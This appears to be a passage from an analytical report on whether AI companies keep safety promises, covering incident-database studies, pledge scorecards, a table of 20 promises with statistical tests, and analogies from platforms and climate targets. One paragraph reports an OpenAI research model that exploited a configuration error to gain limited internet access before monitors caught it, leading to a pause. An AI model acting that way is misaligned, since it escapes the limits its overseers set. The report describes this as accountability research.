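In the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, which a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This fits the rule, which counts expectations. It also let Anthropic avoid conceding that METR was right about the models Anthropic had in July.

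The wording may have changed within days partly for legal reasons. An S-1 falls under the stricter rule on false statements for companies selling shares for the first time, so "may imminently" became risky once METR had published. Anthropic's securities filings may now be a better source than its blog for its most carefully checked statements about its own dangers.

### "Not a safe AI company"

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger thereby conceded much of Coxon's warning, but one employee's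 opinion does not commit the company to anything.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause.

They are right about the pause, and METR's figures support the charge that Anthropic is moving fast. Whether that makes the company unsafe depends on what would happen if it slowed down alone. Since February, Anthropic has argued that less careful rivals would take the lead. In its September post it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

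Anthropic could make part of that offer checkable without its rivals' agreement. It could publish the limits it would accept if they accepted them too, and say who should be allowed to inspect its training runs.

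## How often is a public response to an AI failure followed by real change?

The episodes at Meta, Google, OpenAI and their rivals are well documented because they were famous, so they can't show how often an ordinary AI failure leads to a fix. To find that out, researchers use databases of AI incidents, whose entries come mostly from news stories.

### What happens after 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded what people and organisations did after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of AI controversies. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of incidents, but only 28% led to what the researchers call reform.

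| Action | Incidents in which anyone did this | Incidents in which an AI company did |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 (51%) | 489 (46%) |
| Investigation | 357 (34%) | 72 (7%) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 (11%) | 97 (9%) |
| Change to the system's design | 112 (11%) | 109 (10%) |
| New law or policy | 79 (7%) | 29 (3%) |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) | 53 (5%) |
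| End of a product or feature | 47 (4%) | 39 (4%) |

These categories are broad. Statements include apologies, but also denials such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. The 28% covers removals, design changes, new laws or policies, and discontinued products, so it includes cases where a company took down a few images as well as cases where a government passed a law. It also includes TikTok publishing its privacy policy in Dutch. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that 22% of incidents involved structural change, but they don't explain the difference.

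The results look better if you include what regulators and courts did. The researchers read the incidents themselves and found 671, or 63%, in which someone did more than make a statement. These actions included refunds, redesigns, staff changes and investigations that had consequences.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to produce the figures in the table. It read each incident's summary and the linked articles, listed who had done what, and then decided whether each kind of action was present. To check its accuracy, three people labelled 200 cases, 20 for each of ten kinds of action. The model agreed with them 87% of the time about what had happened (80% for design changes) and 79% of the time about who had done it.

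The model's 87% accuracy is weak evidence that it counted the rarest actions correctly. Half of the 20 test cases for each action were positive examples, but in the full collection only about one incident in 23 was labeled as ending with a discontinued product. If the model mislabeled just 2% of the roughly 1,000 incidents without a discontinuation, about 20 of the 47 it counted would be false. A test with ten negative examples would probably not reveal that problem. The 4% figure for discontinued products is therefore rough, and it could be too high or too low.

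The model also can't identify changes that news stories leave out. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal changes that companies did not disclose. Retraining, new launch checks and better monitoring are all easy to miss this way. Figma's chief executive, for example, ordered a review of an AI feature suspected of copying other people's designs, but the company never fully disclosed the findings.

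Slow repairs are also easy to miss. The repository entries date from before December 2024 and include the Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, but the company's most important response, a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, came almost a year later.

### Why another study finds 5%

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in a different collection, the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging responses in 2023. By March 2025, only 48 of these incidents (5%) had a tagged response. That is about a tenth of the share for which Xiao and colleagues found a public statement.

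Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Xiao and colleagues had a model look for any statement by those responsible, including a spokesperson's quote in a news story. Richards and colleagues relied on the database editors' tags. Under the database's definition, a response must be official and public, come from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the AI, and acknowledge the incident directly. The editors had hoped companies would submit such responses themselves, but none appears to have done so.

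The tags were also unreliable. Only five of the 163 tagged reports on the 48 incidents met the database's own definition. Many of the others described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Twenty-one reports about fake nude pictures of pupils at a New Jersey high school carried the tag, although nobody knew who had made the pictures.

The figure of five incidents in 962 understates how often companies officially explain AI failures, since Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Character.AI had together published more than five statements by March 2025. Richards and colleagues also complain that companies did not say in their official responses what they would do differently. One of their examples is a short post by Google on X about Gemini's pictures of people. Google explained the fault in a longer post soon afterwards, so the tagged report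 was not the best evidence of its response.

The comparison of similar cases is more useful than the totals. Microsoft responded to offensive tweets by its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its AI products harmed another organisation. Companies also tended to do more when a regulator had authority over the harm. This is plausible but rests on a handful of incidents.

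### Announced plans count as responses

The largest of the three studies has the loosest definition. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from both of these databases and from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They gave a language model one news article per entry and asked it to list everything anyone had done in response. The model listed at least one action for 6,902 entries, or 71%.

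For the AI Incident Database alone, the share was 95%. The same database can therefore give three very different answers:

| What the researchers counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged reports that met the official definition | At most 5 of 962 incidents | 0.5% |
| Any report with a response tag | 48 of 962 incidents | 5% |
| Any response by anyone, as found by a language model | 1,136 of 1,200 entries | 95% |

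The 95% figure is no better as a measure of what companies do, because it includes arrests, lawsuits and regulators' investigations. It also includes announced commitments, and Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not verify that anyone carried them out.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him a refund, and a tribunal then ordered it to pay him about C$812. Both the promise and the payment count as responses in the dataset, but only the payment is a confirmed result. The dataset doesn't record whether the airline updated the chatbot.

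Depending on the database, between 20% and 25% of the entries that the researchers could classify reported that somebody had restricted a system or its use. This is the study's closest figure to a rate of visible change, but some entries are mislabeled. For example, an entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer counts as a restriction because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated tool.

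The researchers had another model compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles. About 87% were faithful. Most of the errors left out a qualification or the source of the claim. These errors are especially serious for anyone tracking promises, because "the company says it has fixed the fault" can become "the company has fixed the fault". The classification also involved judgement, since two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical labels for only 81.

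Another limit is that each entry uses only one article. An article written in the first days of a controversy can't show whether the promises it reports were later kept.

### How pledges made outside a crisis have fared

Researchers have tracked promises more closely when companies made them jointly and governments or campaigners kept a list of them. Companies were not responding to one particular failure when they made these pledges, so they had time to choose the wording.

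Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the pledge. They scored all 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

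The pledge was so vague that, even with yes-or-no indicators, two scorers disagreed at first on nearly a quarter of the 480 decisions. The researchers were fairly generous when in doubt. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make such content.

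The scores also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but a company that wants customers would do that without a pledge.

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a deadline in February 2025. The Midas Project found that ten of the original 16 signatories, including xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge by then, and it gave six companies an F. xAI published its final framework six months late.

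Four more companies have signed since. In December 2025, about ten months after the original deadline, METR counted 12 published frameworks, which means 60% of the 20 signatories had published something. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing.

A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against criteria for good risk management. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%. The researchers also found much of the wording too vague for anyone to check whether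 a company had kept its commitments.

Companies can also weaken a framework after getting credit for it. Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) allows companies to change their approaches if they publicly explain why. A company that openly weakens its framework may therefore still be keeping the Seoul pledge.

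### Silence and inaction look the same

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, reviewed what they had reported a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). About 85% gave some information to US Senator Mark Warner, who had asked for it. Fewer than half sent a progress report for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the companies' reports addressed 66% of the commitments.

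A company can address a commitment without keeping it. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, partly because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit. One of these claims was X's statement that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", which didn't say what the teams did.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) gave its lowest rating both to commitments that a company had not met and to those on which the company had given no information. Companies that had not submitted a report at all received 65.5% of these low ratings. Some of them may have done nothing, but others may have done good work without reporting it.

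Google's rating on educating the public depended on which of its reports was assessed. It got "partially met" for a brief progress update but "met" for its letter to Warner, which described a €25 million contribution and information panels for voters. The Brennan Center used the better rating for each company's final result, but a company that had sent only the brief update would have kept the lower one.

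Wang and colleagues' scores have the same weakness. Suppose one company does 80% of what it promised and publishes evidence for 65% of that work, while another does 52% and publishes evidence for all of it. Both would score 52%. If companies describe their work honestly, the score is the minimum they did, but if they exaggerate, they may have done less.

The missing evidence is a stronger sign of inaction for some promises than for others. Companies can have security reasons for not discussing how they protect model weights, but a bug bounty can't work unless outsiders know about it. Half of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments scored zero on the bug bounty commitment, and they had little apparent reason to keep such a program secret.

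### What base rate can a reader use?

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases, and it gives a reader a starting point for judging a new case. No dataset found so far links the individual promises in companies' crisis statements to what the companies did later. Xiao and colleagues found a statement in 51% of incidents and a reform in 28%. People usually compare these two figures instead, but the paper does not report how many incidents had both, and governments made some of the reforms.

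The table allows a rough estimate for companies. The counts of incidents in which companies removed something, changed a design, changed a policy or ended a product add up to 274, but some incidents are counted more than once. If the overlap is the same as in the whole dataset, companies made at least one of these changes in about 225 incidents, or 21%. If they also made a public statement in all of those incidents, about 46% of the 489 incidents with a company statement would also have such a change.

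A reader could start by assuming that a company makes some visible change in about one in five reported incidents, and in somewhat under half of those where it has responded publicly. After a statement, the chance that it ends the product or feature is at most 8%. Any repairs that outsiders can't see would make the true rates higher. But the visible changes include trivial ones, and nobody has checked whether the changes worked or matched what the company had promised.

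The databases also mix very different cases. About a third of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied involved a large technology company, and 41 were Tesla crashes. Others were anonymous scams or mistakes by the police. A chatbot company facing a worldwide controversy may be more likely than average to change something, because reporters are watching and it controls the product.

The Seoul pledge is a closer comparison for a promise to publish a safety document. Six of the 16 original signatories had fulfilled it completely soon after the deadline. That is a small sample of one kind of promise, and the companies had nine months to prepare. There is no good reason to assume the same rate for promises to retrain a model or improve its monitoring, which are harder to keep and much harder to check.

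## Does the timing of a promise around bad press predict whether it is kept?

When a company makes a promise during a scandal, its obvious motive is to end the scandal. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Cynics think promises made under pressure are empty. The company needs better headlines right away, they argue, and reporters will have moved on by the time anyone can check the promise. If the cynics are right, companies will keep a smaller share of the promises they make after bad press than of those they make at calmer times.

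Others think companies are more likely to keep promises they make under pressure. After a scandal, reporters, regulators and opposing lawyers all read the company's statement, and some of them will come back to it. Hardly anyone may read a pledge in a policy document published when there is no controversy.

It's also possible that timing matters less than the kind of promise. A company may be more likely to keep a promise if it has named a date, if its customers would notice a failure, or if a court could enforce it. If so, companies would keep promises of the same kind about equally often, regardless of when they made them.

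Pressure and precision overlap as explanations, because pressure can lead a company to make a more precise promise. A week after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI went from promising parental controls "soon" to promising them within a month. If the lawsuit led OpenAI to set the deadline, and the deadline led it to deliver the controls, then both pressure and precision helped.

### Twenty promises compared

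The table compares 14 promises that companies made under pressure, in response to a particular news story or lawsuit, with six made in calm. The number of days is the time from the first wide coverage or lawsuit to the promise. A promise is visible if outsiders could see the promised act itself, such as a new feature, a published document or an appointment. It is enforceable if a court or regulator could order the company to do the specific thing it promised.

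| Promise | Days | Dated? | Visible or internal | Enforceable? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: free former staff from exit terms | 1 | No | Visible | No | Kept on time |
| xAI: publish every prompt change | 1–2 | No | Visible | No | Partly kept |
| xAI: block unreviewed prompt changes | 1–2 | No | Internal | No | Unknown |
| OpenAI: publish a report on Hugging Face | 3 | No | Visible | No | Kept on time |
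| OpenAI: test for sycophancy before launches | 5 | No | Internal | No | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: give expert testers more weight | 5 | No | Internal | No | Unknown |
| xAI: fix image safeguards | Up to 6 | No | Visible | No | Partly kept |
| Microsoft: allow 100 Bing turns a day | About 7 | No | Visible | No | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: parental controls | 7 | Yes | Visible | No | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: contacts with Canadian police | Up to 16 | No | Internal | No | Unknown |
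| OpenAI: teenage settings when in doubt | 21 | No | Visible | No | Partly kept |
| OpenAI: pause after severe alerts | 36 | No | Internal | No | Unknown |
| Meta: parental controls for characters | About 60 | Yes | Visible | No | Replaced |
| Character.AI: end open-ended chat for minors | About 370 | Yes | Visible | No | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety | Calm | Yes | Internal | No | Unknown |
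| OpenAI: bug bounty that covers its models | Calm | No | Visible | No | Partly kept |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Calm | No | Internal | No | Dropped |
| xAI: publish a safety framework | Calm | Yes | Visible | No | Kept late |
| OpenAI: one more independent director | Calm | Yes | Visible | Yes | Kept on time |
| OpenAI: resources for its foundation | Calm | No | Internal | Yes | Unknown |

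The day counts are rough. For example, The Decoder dates xAI's statement about its prompts to 16 May 2025, while CNBC Africa reports that it came out late on Thursday (15 May). The "up to" figures count from the earliest plausible date, such as the day of the Tumbler Ridge attack.

Companies kept six of the 14 promises they made under pressure (43%) and two of the six they made in calm (33%), counting the late one as kept. Excluding promises whose outcome is unknown, the figures are six of ten and two of four. Neither comparison gives much support to the cynics or to those who think pressure works. Companies didn't do much better on larger sets of promises made in calm. The White House signatories averaged about 50% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, and eight of the 20 Seoul signatories published no safety framework.

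Companies kept five of the nine promises they made within a week of the bad news, but only one of the five they made later. This may be partly because easy promises can be made quickly. Microsoft only had to raise a limit it had set itself, and OpenAI was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in when it promised a report.

The kind of promise appears to matter more:

- Companies kept seven of the 12 visible promises but only one of the eight internal ones.
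- They kept four of the six dated promises and four of the 14 undated ones.
- Only two of the promises are enforceable. OpenAI kept one of them, and the other is unknown.

The Italian regulator's demands to OpenAI would have added more enforceable cases, but the regulator wrote them, so they weren't OpenAI's promises.

Comparing promises of the same kind doesn't show an effect of timing either. Companies kept five of the nine visible promises they made under pressure and two of the three they made during calm periods. They kept one of the five internal promises they made under pressure and none of the three they made during calm periods.

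The gap between visible and internal promises partly results from the definitions, since an internal change is one that outsiders can't see. The outcomes of six of the eight internal promises are unknown, so companies may have kept anywhere from one to seven of the eight. Seven of eight would be higher than the visible rate.

OpenAI's promise to pause work after severe alerts is one of the six. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also says that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt. This suggests that OpenAI is keeping the promise, though OpenAI is the only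 source for all of it. The rule also gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert before they have to pause, and the article doesn't report how long they took in September.

### Why the table cannot settle the matter

Even a much larger gap would prove little with so few promises. As an invented example, suppose companies had kept six of seven promises made under pressure and three of six made in calm periods. The gap between 86% and 50% would look impressive, but it would be based on only 13 promises.

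Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. Nine of the 13 promises were kept, and seven of the 13 are in the "pressure" group. There are 1,716 ways to choose seven promises from 13, and 456 of them give a result at least as unlikely as this one, in either direction. So if timing made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this unlikely about 27% of the time (a p-value of 0.27). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they take a difference seriously.

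The real counts are even weaker evidence. Leaving out the unknowns, the split is six of ten in one group and two of four in the other, which is the most likely split if timing has no effect.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 80% of promises kept and 50%, a study would need about 39 promises in each group, using the usual 5% significance threshold. Fisher's test is stricter and would need about 45. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% against 50%, would take hundreds.

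Those figures are for independent promises, but the 20 promises in the table come from only 17 statements. Two promises from one statement share a company, a crisis and often the same staff, so they provide less information than two promises from different companies. If the outcomes of promises from the same statement had a correlation of 0.5, a larger study that took two promises from every statement would need 1.5 times as many promises, or 59 in each group instead of 39.

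The result also depends on which promises the table includes, so an author could support either side without falsifying any grades. OpenAI's August plan after the Hugging Face break-in contained 12 promises, and the table includes one of them. Adding the other 11, none of which is known to have been kept in full, would lower the share of promises made under pressure that were kept from 43% to 24%. Leaving out xAI would instead raise it to six of 11, compared with one of five for promises made in calm.

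OpenAI made 12 of the 20 promises, so the table mostly reflects one company's habits. xAI made four and kept none on time. The difference between those two companies may matter more than dates or news coverage.

Fame also skews the sample, perhaps especially for promises made in calm periods. OpenAI's pledge of computing power and Anthropic's promise to pause are famous largely because people later accused the companies of breaking them. A promise that a company quietly kept would be much harder to find, which would make promises made in calm periods look less reliable than they are.

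The effect of the press is also hard to separate from that of regulators and courts, because severe cases attract all three, as happened before OpenAI released its parental controls. If OpenAI delivered the controls on time because it feared the attorneys general it had consulted, the news coverage may have contributed very little. Separating these causes would require cases with bad press but no regulator, and cases with a regulator but little press.

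Reporters don't check all promises equally either. Nine of them tested whether Grok would still undress people, because the scandal was huge and anyone could run the test. Nobody has done anything similar for OpenAI's promise to give its expert testers more weight. Extra checking can expose a failure, but it can also turn an "unknown" into a "kept", so it isn't obvious whether it makes promises made under pressure look worse or better.

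Finally, the grade can depend on when someone checks: xAI's promise would have earned a better one in autumn 2025 than in spring 2026. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing the full text of Grok's system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got no credit. By April 2026 xAI had apparently stopped, and Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

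A better study would start with a complete list of statements from a fixed period, including dull ones. The researchers would sort the promises before checking whether they were kept, and the graders would not know which ones followed bad press. Until somebody does that, the best large samples come from other industries.

### Bad press and platform rules

Social media companies seem to change their rules more often when they get bad press. Political communication researchers collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, about a third of them critical, published by 26 mainstream English-language news outlets between 2005 and the start of 2021. The researchers also used archived web pages to identify 252 substantial changes to the platforms' policies since 2007, such as new terms of service, privacy policies or community guidelines.

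They then added up the critical coverage since each platform's last change and tested whether another change came sooner when there was more of it. For each additional unit of critical coverage, the chance of a change at any given moment was 6% higher. The link was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and had disappeared by about 32 weeks. It didn't detectably depend on how profitable the company was or whether the criticism was about its policies.

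This is some evidence that pressure produces action. The researchers also checked whether the policy changes had caused the bad press, and found no sign of it over the following one to four weeks. But they did not run an experiment, and their software classified articles correctly only about 80% of the time. More coverage of regulatory action also went with fewer policy changes, which doesn't fit the expectation that regulators speed things up. Companies may prefer to know what a regulator wants before rewriting their rules, though the study doesn't test this.

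The study applies only partly to AI companies. It covers Meta and Google, which also develop AI, and their executives presumably still follow press coverage. But the researchers counted changes without examining their content, so a new privacy policy counted whether it protected users or the company. They also didn't check whether anyone had promised the changes. And a company can rewrite a policy far more easily than it can retrain a model.

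Some changes made under pressure don't last. In October 2020, Meta promised to stop running political ads for an indefinite period after the US election. It lifted the ban the following March.

### Shocks and exceptions

Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* describes a cycle in which this kind of retreat is normal. An incident shocks and outrages the public, and the platform makes an exception to its usual practice. The exception applies only in specific circumstances, often on the platform's own terms, and the company can quietly undo it later.

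The main example is Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. After Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in 2012, fares reportedly more than doubled. After complaints, Uber dropped the surge on 1 November and promised to pay drivers double without taking its usual cut. The offer ended a day later and cost Uber a reported $100,000.

After New York's attorney general investigated, Uber agreed in July 2014 to cap its prices during emergencies. It extended the cap across the United States, but not to other countries. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and fares out of the area rose to as much as four times the normal level. Uber removed the surge pricing after another outcry, offered refunds and later apologised.

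Uber had kept its promise, but the promise didn't cover Australia. By the grades used here, the American cap would count as a success, even though the same thing happened again five months later. X's January announcement about Grok's images had a similar gap, because some of its restrictions applied only where such content was illegal.

Ananny and Gillespie also suspect, without offering direct evidence, that Uber had studied its past prices and chosen a cap that would rarely limit fares. An AI company that sets its own threshold could do something similar, since it knows its test results before anyone else does.

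Uber's cap applied only during "abnormal disruptions", so when a blizzard threatened New York, someone had to decide whether the storm qualified. Uber said it would apply the cap only if New York declared a state of emergency. Ananny and Gillespie present this as a clever way to pass on an awkward decision. More encouragingly, it also gave the public a condition that anyone could check. OpenAI's statement that it pauses work "when we need to" includes no such condition.

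The paper explains how a company can keep a promise and change very little. But it can't show how often outrage leads to lasting change, because it contains no counts and Ananny and Gillespie chose examples that fit the cycle. They mention in passing that some such incidents led to substantive changes in design or policy.

### Climate targets that disappeared

The best numbers come from climate policy. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that expired in 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's emissions in one of two standard categories. Together, the companies were responsible for about 5% of the world's annual emissions.

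Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) had not disclosed their results by 2021. Jiang and colleagues say these targets "disappeared".

The failure rate depends heavily on how you count the targets that disappeared. Among companies that disclosed a result, only about 12% failed (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025). But when Jiang and colleagues used companies' own emissions data to work out what had happened to some of the missing targets, they found that 63% would have failed. Other targets disappeared because companies replaced them with more ambitious ones. The pandemic doesn't explain much, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

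The unknown promises in the table might divide in a similar way, though there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

The failures received little attention. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of 48 successes and three failures, and none of the 320 disappearances. Companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly when they first announced the targets, but those that missed them suffered no significant fall in either measure or in their share price.

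This supports the cynics' account of the incentives, because a company could gain from making a promise and lose nothing by breaking it. But most of the companies kept their promises. Some may have cut emissions for other reasons, such as saving money on energy, and others may have set targets they expected to meet.

News coverage seems to have helped a little. About 64% of companies with above-average coverage of their emissions met their targets, compared with 58% of the rest. This is only a correlation, and companies with more coverage may differ in other ways. Success was less common in countries that required environmental disclosure, mainly because more targets disappeared there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. They also consider that reports of success may have been less reliable in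 other countries.

The study is much larger than anything available for AI, but it covers only one kind of promise. Every target had a date and a number, and companies had years to meet it. Emissions are also measured in standard units, while AI companies have no equivalent for "improved safeguards". The researchers didn't compare targets set after a scandal with those set at other times, so their results can't directly show whether timing matters. The results do suggest that even a precise, dated promise can disappear without anyone noticing, so the high score for dated promises in the table may be partly due to the reporters who were watching.

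The three failures that reached the news came from FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing company Gildan, and all three had admitted them in their sustainability reports. Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6% relative to what the market would predict around the time of the news story, and FedEx's fell about 4%. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the news caused the falls, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit a failure more than those that hide it. An AI company that has missed a deadline would have the same reason to keep quiet.
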